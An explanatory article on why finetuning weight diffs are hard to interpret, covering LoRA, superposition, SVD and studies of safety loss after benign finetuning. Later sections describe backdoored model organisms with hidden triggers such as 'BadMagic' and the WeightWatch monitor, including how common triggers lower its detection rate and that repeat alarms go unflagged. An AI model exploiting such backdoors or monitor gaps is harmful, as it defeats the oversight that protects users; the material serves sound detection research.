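# Why the weight changes from finetuning are hard to interpret, and what finetuning datasets can and cannot tell instead

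## Finetuning and weight diffs

Finetuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A company that wants a chatbot for its products will usually take an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on some thousands of examples of good answers. The base model may be a raw text predictor or a chat model that has already been finetuned several times. The new model behaves differently but has the same architecture, and only its weights, the numbers inside it, have changed. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight diff, which contains every change that finetuning made to the model but cannot be read like text. In the MIT thesis *Learning to Interpret Language Model Diffs*, Goel (2025) calls such changes "semantically meaningful but often difficult to interpret".

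### Weights, activations and logits

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in full.

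The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Gaperon, the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feedforward block, which works on each token's vector separately.

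Most of the arithmetic in both blocks is matrix multiplication. A matrix W is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying a vector x by W produces a new vector Wx, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The numbers in W are the weights, and a step that multiplies by W is called a linear layer. There are a few other kinds of operations between the linear layers. For instance, a feedforward block multiplies by one matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single one.

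A model's weights stay the same while it runs, whatever text a user types, but its activations depend on the input. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so at any point the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it. When finetuning changes a weight in an early layer, it therefore alters the input to every later layer, including layers whose own weights have hardly changed.

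After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the first token gets about 2.7 times the probability of the second.

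### What finetuning does to the weights

In supervised finetuning, the finetuning dataset consists of pairs: a prompt x and the answer y that the developer would like to see. For each pair, the training program computes how probable the model makes the desired answer, token by token, and sums up the shortfall in a single number, the loss:

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the answer and y₍<t₎ is the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model already gives high probability to each token of the answer. For every trainable weight, the program then computes the direction in which a tiny change would reduce the loss, moves the weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch of pairs. The loss has no term for prompts outside the dataset, so the program neither measures nor corrects the effect of these steps on the model's answers on other subjects.

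Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but without using prewritten answers. The model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

For any one matrix in the model, the weight diff is

ΔW = W_finetuned − W_base

and the weight diff of the whole model is the collection of these differences over all its matrices. Adding it to the base model gives back the finetuned model exactly, which is why nothing the model learned can be missing from it. It is also very large. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, or about 16.8 million. In the layout that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, work with, a layer has four square attention matrices and two feedforward matrices four times that size. With vectors of 4,096 entries this makes about 201 million weights per layer, and 6.4 billion over 32 layers. If the developer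 trains all the weights, the diff has as many numbers as the model.

Hu and colleagues were looking for a way round this expense. Storing a separate copy of GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, for every task was impractical, and they guessed that the change a task requires is much simpler than the matrices it applies to. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the base model and learns the change to each chosen matrix as a product of two thin ones:

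ΔW = BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer sets r, the rank of the adapter, in advance, usually far below d and k.

For example, a rank-1 adapter could have the column B = (1, 2) and the row A = (3, 0, −1). Their product BA has the rows (3, 0, −1) and (6, 0, −2). The second row is twice the first, and for any rank-1 choice of B and A, every row of the product is a multiple of A. For an input x, Ax is a single number that measures how far x points along A, and the adapter adds that number times B to the layer's output. An adapter of rank r does this with r pairs of columns and rows and adds up the results.

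A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 numbers in B and 4,096 in A, or 8,192 in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3, which cut the storage for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Even a rank of one or two was enough on the tasks they tried, although GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 entries. This shows that a low-rank change is enough to learn such tasks, but not that ordinary finetuning, which can change every weight, produces a low-rank change.

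Training starts with B at zero, so ΔW is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the model by adding BA to the base weights. Someone who downloads a merged model sees only full-sized matrices and has to subtract the base weights to recover the small change.

### Three questions about a finetune

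Someone who asks what a finetune did to a model may want to know which data the developer used, how the model's behaviour changed, or which internal mechanism produces the change. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as if it answered the others.

Suppose a company finetunes a chat model on several thousand polite, harmless customer-support conversations about deliveries, refunds and lost passwords. The new model handles support questions well, but it also helps with some requests that the base model refused, such as writing a phishing email. "Customer-support conversations" is a complete description of the training data, but it leaves out the change in refusals, which the company would most want to know about. Someone who read every conversation in the dataset would have no obvious reason to suspect that change.

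The company is invented, but the effect is well documented. The nearest published case is *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of finetuning on telecommunications data. On one test, the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered harmfully rose from 5.0% to 36.7% after finetuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used general instruction data with no safety-related questions, and both of the open models it tested complied with substantially more unsafe requests after finetuning on either of its two datasets. One of these models, finetuned on the same data with the same settings, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests depending on the random seed, so even a full description of the data and training recipe would not be enough to predict the behaviour precisely.

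After finetuning, a model might comply with more harmful requests because its activations no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or because the activations still do but the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these possibilities in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It took the difference between the model's activations on harmless and harmful prompts as a direction for perceived harmfulness, and the difference between its activations on compliant and refusing answers as a direction for compliance. Finetuning on benign data moved the activations for a set of harmful requests only slightly along the harmfulness direction, but much further along the compliance direction. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts also still formed clearly separate groups. The activations therefore still contain information about harm, but this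 kind of measurement cannot show whether later layers use it as they did before.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) describe finetuning as damaging more of the refusal mechanism. They located a small group of directions that carry refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that harmful prompts activated them less and less as finetuning progressed. The refusal directions they located afresh in the finetuned model had also rotated away from the original ones. However, their main analysis used ten deliberately harmful training examples, so it is weak evidence about a harmless support dataset. The two accounts may also overlap, since a shift towards compliance and a loss of refusal could be partly the same change measured in two ways.

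The disagreement matters for choosing a repair, but not for someone who only wants to know whether the model refuses less. Zhang and colleagues propose removing, before training, the examples that push the model furthest towards compliance, while Asif and Amiri keep the data and penalise changes along the refusal directions.

### The WeightDiffQA task

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) defines what it means to understand a weight diff through a task called WeightDiffQA. The inputs are two models, the original M and its finetuned version M′, and a question q, in ordinary language, about how they differ. The output is an answer to q, also in ordinary language. Under this definition, understanding a weight diff means answering such questions accurately, and understanding it comprehensively means being able to do so for any such question. For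 example, q could be "What topic were you trained on?", or it could ask which requests M′ accepts and M refuses, or which layers are responsible for that difference.

The definition doesn't specify a method. Researchers can analyse the weights, compare the two models' activations, use a black-box method (one that works only from inputs and outputs), or, as Goel and colleagues do, train an adapter that makes the finetuned model describe its own changes. The difficulty depends heavily on the diff and on the question being asked. Two models differ little if one has only been taught a single additional fact, but if M has random weights and M′ is fully trained, the diff covers everything M′ can do.

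The task is attractive partly because researchers can check the answers. In most work on interpreting neural networks, nobody knows the correct interpretation beforehand, so it is hard to tell a good method from one that produces merely plausible explanations. Here, a researcher can choose the answer first and build models to match it. A model deliberately finetuned to have a known property, so that others can test methods on it, is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

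Goel and colleagues made 4,760 weight diffs, each a rank-1 LoRA adapter with its own hidden topic. One makes a model bring up the NBA, the American basketball league, when the user's message opens with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits. If the user then asks whether language models are smart, the model compares them to star players such as LeBron James. If the code is wrong or missing, the model responds like a normal assistant. A behaviour that appears only with a particular input is called a backdoor, and that input is its trigger. An attacker could use a trigger in the same way to hide harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving false medical advice.

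Backdoors also show why it is useful that the task's inputs exclude the finetuning dataset. Developers often do not disclose the data, and some datasets are too large for anyone to read through. How much this matters depends on who is examining the model.

A developer checking its own finetuned model typically has the dataset and the weights from before and after training, and knows what it meant to teach. It lacks a list of the unintended changes, which its own tests may not cover. Developers who use a hosted finetuning service have less access. They upload their data, the provider trains and runs the model, and they can examine the result only by sending it prompts.

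A user who downloads a finetuned model can compute the full weight diff if the publisher names the base model and that model is public, but the dataset may well be unavailable. This user is also the most at risk from a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it during ordinary testing.

Outside auditors have only the access the developer grants, which can range from complete weights and data to a chat window. They may not get the base model. Goel and colleagues mention an earlier auditing exercise whose rules did not allow access to it. Without the base model, an auditor can't compute a weight diff and has to look for the effects of finetuning in the finished model alone.

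## Why weight diffs resist direct reading

For a model with 8 billion weights, the weight diff is a list of 8 billion numbers, nearly all of them small. Picking out the largest ones and asking what each does is a natural first step, but it will probably reveal little, for several reasons. These obstacles are fairly independent of one another, so a method that overcomes one can still fail because of another.

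### Single weights and superposition

A diff is hard to read number by number because a single weight usually doesn't have a separate function, such as making basketball words more likely when the text is about sport. In language models, features (properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about sport") rarely correspond to single entries of an activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron (one entry of the vector in the middle of a feedforward block) that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context.

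The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets out this hypothesis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in very small networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions.

Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so five features in a plane must overlap. Suppose they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart, and the network measures each feature by how far the activation points in its direction. If only the feature at 0° is present, with strength 1, the network gets 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Setting the negative and small positive values to zero gives the right answer. But if the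 features at 0° and 144° are both present, the network gets only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. The arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. Most features in text are rare, so the benefit of representing more features outweighs the occasional errors.

This makes the weights hard to read. A weight multiplies one coordinate of the input and adds the result to one coordinate of the output. In the pentagon, the first coordinate contains a part of all five features, so changing a weight that acts on this coordinate alters the effect of all five. Each entry of ΔW is a change to a weight of this kind.

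Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a single weight still has a describable role. They ran the model on a body of text with one feedforward weight intact and then set to zero, and recorded where the next-token predictions changed most. They then gave those places to a language model, which proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program. For a model trained on Python code, one rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

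To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only at the places that the rule picks out. The share of the lost accuracy that this brings back (measured by the loss) is the recovery. They then did the opposite, restoring the weight only at the places that the rule leaves out, and called the share that came back the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A rule that always applies would get a perfect score, so rules had to apply to at most half of the text. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75, and as robustly interpretable if the same rule also scored well, both on average and reliably, across ten samples of new text.

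In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights, 12% of the sampled weights passed on the text from which the rules came, 5% passed on one fresh sample and 0.4% were robustly interpretable. So most of the rules that looked right had merely fitted the particular text. In a small model trained on simple stories, the robust share was 1.5%. The share was much higher in two models whose training forces almost all weights to be exactly zero: 9.6% of the remaining weights in a sparse counterpart of the story model, and 15% in the sparse model of Python code. (The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which does not match these robust rates.)

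The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the exact percentages. Using a different language model to write the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would fail the test. In the ordinary models, hardly any single weight had a large effect, so the low rates there may partly reflect weights whose effects are too small to measure, rather than weights with complicated roles.

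Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whole models, not diffs. The equivalent test for a diff would reset one changed weight at a time to its base value. A diff from narrow finetuning could be more readable than the full weights because it performs fewer functions. However, its entries use the same coordinates as the base model's weights, and most models people finetune are ordinary dense models.

### Different factors for the same update

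A LoRA adapter looks more promising, since it has far fewer numbers. However, the numbers in its two factors are partly arbitrary. Take a rank-1 adapter with the column B = (1, 2) and the row A = (3, 4). Then

ΔW = BA = [[3, 4], [6, 8]]

Doubling B to (2, 4) and halving A to (1.5, 2) gives the same product, [[3, 4], [6, 8]]. The two adapters therefore produce exactly the same finetuned model, but someone comparing their files entry by entry would find every number different and conclude that they had nothing in common.

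At rank 1 the only freedom is to rescale the two factors, including by a negative number. Higher ranks allow much more. A rank-2 adapter adds two products, b₁a₁ + b₂a₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the columns of B and a₁ and a₂ the rows of A. The columns b₁ + b₂ and b₂, with the rows a₁ and a₂ − a₁, give

(b₁ + b₂)a₁ + b₂(a₂ − a₁) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂

which is the same update. If an analyst had worked out that b₁ pushes the model towards basketball and b₂ towards formal language, an equally valid version of the adapter would have a column that does both. In general, for any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A give the same ΔW as B and A.

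This ambiguity is easy to remove by multiplying the LoRA factors together or converting them to a standard form, and it doesn't arise in models finetuned without LoRA. But the base model has a similar ambiguity, which multiplying out an adapter does not remove. An attention block multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix V, takes a weighted average over tokens, then multiplies by an output matrix O. If we rotate the vectors that V produces and build the reverse rotation into O, the entries of both matrices change but the model's behaviour stays exactly the same.

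Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used this trick on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion weights. They rotated the matrices in two of its layers, in one case also reordering the parts of the attention block, and then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Training changed many of the same weights as an ordinary run in the unrotated layers, but in the rotated layers the overlap fell to chance level. Which entries of a diff are nonzero therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This doesn't affect comparisons between two finetunes of the same published base model, which share coordinates, but it makes entry-by-entry comparison across different base models meaningless.

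### Inputs and later layers

Even when ΔW is known exactly, its effect depends on the vector it multiplies. In the example above,

ΔW(4, −3) = (3·4 − 4·3, 6·4 − 8·3) = (0, 0)

ΔW(1, 0) = (3, 6)

For the first input, the finetuned layer gives the same output as the base layer, and for the second it adds (3, 6). Both vectors could be activations of the same model on different prompts. The factor A = (3, 4) determines how much of B the layer adds. Predicting what the update does in practice therefore requires knowing which prompts produce activations that point along A, but the diff contains neither prompts nor activations. With 4,096 dimensions instead of two, a rank-1 update has no effect on any input perpendicular to A, and these inputs span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions.

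The same change to a layer's output can matter for one prompt and be lost on another, because the output then passes through a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero. Suppose that finetuning adds (3, 6) to the layer's output for two inputs, and that the base layer's outputs for them are (−5, 1) and (−2, 1). The sums are (−2, 7) and (1, 7). For the first input, the first entry after ReLU is 0 both before and after finetuning, so that part of the change disappears. For the second input, the same entry goes from 0 to 1, and every later layer receives a signal that was absent before.

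Changes in different layers also interact. With two linear layers and no nonlinear function between them, the total change is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

The first term is the early layer's change passed through the old later layer. The second is the later layer's change applied to its old input. The third exists only because both layers changed, so reading ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ separately would miss it. For a stack of 32 such layers, the same expansion has 2³² − 1 terms, or about 4.3 billion.

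If the changes are small, most of those terms are negligible, because a product of several small matrices is much smaller still. Adding up the layers' separate effects is then a fair approximation, though it can fail where a nonlinear function switches an entry on or off, as in the ReLU example. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that a network's parts need not combine linearly, so a complete causal account of n parts would take 2ⁿ runs, one for each subset of the parts.

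One can still easily find the effect of finetuning on a particular prompt by running the original and finetuned models on it and comparing the results. But this tests chosen prompts rather than reading the diff, so it only reveals changes that those prompts bring out. Finding a backdoor this way requires a prompt that contains the trigger.

### Dependence on the base model

In the example, the update adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the layer's output. Whether this makes the model more polite or more inclined to talk about basketball depends on how the later layers use that direction, which is determined mostly by the base model's weights. Similarly, what A = (3, 4) detects depends on what the earlier layers represent along that direction. If someone added the same ΔW to an unrelated model of the same size, it would presumably do something quite different, or nothing useful.

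How much this matters depends on whether finetuning mostly adjusts mechanisms that the base model already has or builds new ones. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied this question on artificial tasks. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied it on a more natural task, entity tracking, which means keeping track of the things a text mentions and their properties. Models finetuned on mathematics are better at entity tracking, and the study found that they use largely the same circuit, or set of cooperating components, as the base model. They did better mainly because they handled information about the correct entity's position better. A diff for such a model would contain the changes that improved the circuit but not the circuit itself.

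That result covers one ability in one family of models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models more broadly using crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary of features from the activations of two models. It trained one crosscoder on a base model and a version with supervised finetuning, and another on the base model and a version with reinforcement learning. It then scored each feature by how strongly one model represents it relative to the other, with 0.5 meaning equally strongly. In both comparisons, most features scored near 0.5, and features that belong almost entirely to one model were rare. Those rare features were distributed very differently after supervised finetuning than after reinforcement learning. Crosscoders are imperfect, but this result agrees with the earlier one that a finetuned model mostly uses features the base model already had.

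In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) looked for the same pattern in the weights. Any matrix can be split into pairs of directions, called singular vectors, each pair with its own strength. For each pair, the matrix multiplies the input's component along the first direction by the strength and adds that much of the second direction to the output. Qi and colleagues used the base matrix's pairs as coordinates to divide the update, ΔW, into three parts. The first changes only the strengths of existing pairs, the second connects existing input directions to different output directions, and the third involves directions that the base matrix did not use. The third part can be nonzero only if the matrix is not square.

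Qi and colleagues then added selected parts back to the base model and tested it on mathematics problems. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the model by at least one point, leaving out the changes in strength lowered the score by at most 4.3 points. The exception was a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the outputs of the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell by 20.3 points, and it often repeated itself, writing "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46. They conclude that training after the base stage mainly reconnects and extends existing pathways.

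The evidence for this is weaker than the figure of 24 out of 25 makes it seem. In a square matrix with 4,096 pairs, the strengths are only one in 4,096 of the coordinates, so almost any update will lie mostly in the others. In all but two of the training sequences, the changes in strength made up at most about 1% of the update's squared size, and removing a random part of the same size also did little harm. The decomposition still illustrates the dependence on the base model very well, because nobody can write down this description of ΔW without W. The part of the update that uses previously unused directions also shows that finetuning does not always stick to directions the model already used.

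### Size, sparsity and rank

Ranking weight changes by size does not reliably show which ones matter most, because a large change can have no effect on some inputs. The usual measure of the size of ΔW is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The update [[3, 4], [6, 8]] has a norm of √125, or about 11.2, but it has no effect on the input (4, −3).

Measurements on real models show a similar mismatch. Developers often apply supervised finetuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Qi and colleagues studied models trained in this order and found that the norm of the reinforcement learning update was between 0.004 and 0.17 times that of the whole update. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that updates from supervised finetuning were 10 to 100 times larger than those from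 reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning substantially improved reasoning. An analyst who subtracted the base model's weights from the final model's and sorted the differences by size would see almost nothing of the reinforcement learning stage.

Large changes can also be a sign of too much training. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) finetuned a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics and saved copies along the way. Moderate training changed the weights smoothly and by modest amounts, while excessive training produced very large shifts with sharp spikes. Those spikes would come first if the weight changes were sorted by size.

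Qi and colleagues found in two training sequences that parts of an update with equal size can differ greatly in importance. In one sequence, removing the changes in strength lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the update with the same norm lowered it by 15.2. In the other, which was based on DeepSeek-R1, the changes in strength mattered more than a random part.

Counting the weights that changed might seem more informative than adding up the sizes of the changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised finetuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Reinforcement learning therefore seemed to act on a small part of the network, which would give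 an analyst much less to read.

Rounding explains part of that pattern. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a stored weight changes only if a single training step moves it by more than about 1/256 of its value. Reinforcement learning steps are usually small, and many fall below this threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any change of up to 0.00001 as no change, but the threshold for a weight of 0.001 is about 0.000004, so their method missed some changes that the format recorded.

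Zhu and colleagues repeated the count with a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised finetuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports 12% and 22% for two further supervised models. So the gap between the two kinds of training is real, but its size depends on the method of counting. When Zhu and colleagues took larger steps by raising the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work in which storing the weights in a more precise format had the same effect without improving performance, which suggests that many of the additional changes didn't help.

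The training data also matters, as does the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found 91% of weights unchanged after supervised finetuning on filtered answers from the model itself. Preference training on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. They concluded that the familiarity of the data matters more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning, plain gradient descent changed fewer weights and produced updates with a lower effective rank than AdamW, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. A sparse diff may therefore reflect how the developer trained the model more than what the model learned.

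The locations of the changes are not much more informative about the data. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights had changed in one middle layer of five models, which different developers had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning on different data. They divided the number of weights that changed in both of two models by the number that changed in at least one. For most matrices the average was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 if the locations were random. The base model evidently influences which weights change, whatever the data. *Sparsity Curse*, however, found that the updates of different reinforcement-learned models did not point in shared directions. Both findings can be true because two runs can change the same weights by different amounts or with opposite signs. If both hold up, the values of the changes distinguish one finetune from another better than their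 locations do.

A diff also usually combines the effects of many things the model learned. The difference between a base model and a chat model includes everything from formatting habits to arithmetic. These changes can be partly separated. Arora and colleagues found that resetting just 1–2% of a finetuned model's weights to their base values removed one trained behaviour and largely preserved its other abilities. But they couldn't tell which weights to reset from the weight values alone. They had to name the behaviour beforehand and use a grader to score the model's answers during the search.

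### The structure that diffs do have

Many of these problems also affect a model's full weights. One could argue that diffs should be easier to interpret, because finetuning is short and often has a single purpose, so its changes might follow a simple pattern even if the base model's weights do not.

There is good evidence of such a pattern in reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest pair of directions in each ΔW, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. On reasoning tests, the resulting models reached on average 99% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, but this is compatible with the pattern because rank counts every independent direction, however weak. For example, the matrix [[3, 4], [6, 8.01]] has the full rank of 2, although it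 is almost identical to the earlier rank-1 matrix.

The abstract says this recovers over 99% of the gains, which is a stronger claim. If a base model solves 70% of the problems and the trained model 80%, a reconstruction with 99% of the trained model's accuracy solves 79.2%, which is 92% of the gain. That would still be remarkable for a single pair of directions per matrix. Later work supports the general finding. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that the strongest direction's share of the update grows early in training and is larger with LoRA than with full finetuning. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fits a rank-1 path to the updates over training and treats the rest as noise that does not help with the task.

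This structure reduces some of the obstacles. A rank-1 update has far fewer numbers to read than a full matrix, and its factors are unique up to scale and sign. Superposition is also less of a problem, because a direction can align with a feature even when no single coordinate does. If most of the small changes are noise, an analyst can ignore them.

The effect of the weight changes still depends on the inputs and on the base model. A model with 32 layers and seven large matrices in each would have 224 pairs of directions, and for every pair someone would have to find out which prompts activate it and what the later layers do with the result. The simple pattern also doesn't extend to all finetuning. When Cai and colleagues applied the same procedure to supervised finetuning and to training on another model's outputs, the models needed many more than one pair of directions per matrix to achieve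 their gains. The customer-support company is doing supervised finetuning, since it trains all its model's weights on example conversations.

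## What the weights alone can reveal

Researchers can learn a fair amount from a weight diff without seeing the finetuning dataset. They can add and subtract diffs to change a model's behaviour, split a diff into its strongest directions, or train a second network to predict properties of an adapter from its weights. Most of these methods still need other data, such as ordinary text to run through the model or thousands of labelled adapters.

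### Task arithmetic

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), Ilharco and colleagues treated the weight diff of a whole model as one long vector, τ, and built new models by adding multiples of it to the base weights:

W_new = W_base + λτ

Setting λ to 1 gives the finetuned model, and a value between 0 and 1 usually gives a weaker version of the same change. A negative λ tends to make the model worse at the task that τ came from. Adding the diffs from two tasks often produces a model that can do both.

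Adding weight changes together does not necessarily add their effects. The success of task arithmetic suggests that many finetuning updates are small and separate enough for their effects to roughly add up.

Some diffs also work on a different model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites work by Cao and colleagues that added the diff from instruction finetuning to another model with the same architecture, which made that model behave more like an instruction-following one. This probably works only when the models are closely related.

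However, task arithmetic doesn't describe what a diff does. Researchers know that a certain τ is "the arithmetic diff" because they trained the model on arithmetic. Someone who finds an unlabelled diff can add, subtract and scale it, but still has to test the resulting models to find out what it does.

### Splitting a diff into singular directions

A more informative approach is to ask which inputs an update affects most. Take the update from the previous section:

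ΔW = [[3, 4], [6, 8]]

Among all input vectors v of length 1, we want the one for which ΔWv is longest. The squared length of ΔWv is vᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW)v, where ΔWᵀ is ΔW with its rows and columns swapped. In this case

ΔWᵀΔW = [[45, 60], [60, 80]]

Multiplying this matrix by (3, 4) gives (375, 500), which is 125 times (3, 4). Multiplying it by (4, −3) gives (0, 0). The matrix therefore stretches vectors along (3, 4) by a factor of 125 and sends perpendicular vectors to zero, so the unit vector for which ΔW gives the longest output is v = (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). That output is ΔWv = (5, 10), whose length is √125, or about 11.18. Dividing by that length gives the output direction u = (0.447, 0.894).

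These three items describe the whole update. For example, the input (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along v, so the output is 0.6 × 11.18 × (0.447, 0.894) ≈ (3, 6). Multiplying the input by ΔW directly gives the same answer.

Larger matrices need more pairs of these singular vectors. The full split, called the singular value decomposition (SVD), is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the input directions v are perpendicular to one another, the output directions u are too, and the strengths σ, called singular values, run from largest to smallest. The nearly identical matrix [[3, 4], [6, 8.01]] has strengths of about 11.19 and 0.003, so an analyst could ignore the second pair. The decomposition depends only on ΔW, not on how a LoRA adapter factorises it. Apart from the signs of the vectors, it is unique unless two strengths are equal.

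There is also reason to expect the strongest directions to carry information about the training data. A training step on a single example changes a linear layer's matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the step size. If the layer receives the same x at every step, these changes add up to a rank-1 matrix with x as its input direction. Zhong and Raghunathan give this argument for a model trained repeatedly on one example. In ordinary finetuning, the examples vary and the layer's inputs shift as earlier layers change. But an activation pattern that recurs throughout training, such as one produced by a backdoor trigger, could still build up into a strong direction.

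### Monitoring a model with WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitoring method, WeightWatch, on this idea. It uses the base and finetuned weights to choose directions, then checks whether a conversation activates any of them unusually strongly.

In each layer, WeightWatch takes the diffs of two matrices, the output matrix of the attention block and the second matrix of the feedforward block. These are the matrices that write to the residual stream. For each one it computes the SVD and keeps the 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 directions per layer. As the model runs, the program takes the activation after each layer, at every token, and computes its cosine similarity with each of that layer's directions:

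cos(a, u) = a·u / (|a| |u|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The activation (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.8 with u = (0.447, 0.894), and the activation (4, −3) has a similarity of −0.18 with it.

The program first processes a large set of ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for every direction, with separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens. If the normal range for u were −0.3 to 0.5, the similarity of the activation (2, 1) would fall outside it, and the program would flag the conversation and then widen the range to include the new value. An operator has to act on the first alarm, because a second conversation with the same similarity would not be flagged.

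The main test used versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger such as "BadMagic" was present. The nine setups differed in the type of trigger and the training method (LoRA, full finetuning or reinforcement learning). In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations with a trigger, counting both the prompt and the model's answer. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

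The paper gives the 93–100% range for all nine setups, but its results include a LoRA model with a rate of only 66.67%. Any one of three strings triggered that model's backdoor, and two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these strings had already widened the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with three rare triggers, the share of prompts that WeightWatch flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged when answers were included rose only to 69.70%, so common triggers don't fully explain the low rate.

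The results also depend on how well the backdoored models were trained. An earlier version of the full-finetuning experiment used a small dataset of uneven quality, and the resulting models were often incoherent. On these models, WeightWatch detected an average of 99%, 56% and 73% of completions for the three kinds of trigger. With better data, these figures rose to 100%, 100% and 93%.

WeightWatch can flag a trigger before the backdoor works. In six of the nine full finetuning runs, it flagged every triggered prompt after 100 training steps, although the backdoors only became established around step 250. A flag is therefore evidence that finetuning changed how the model processes a piece of text, not that the model will misbehave.

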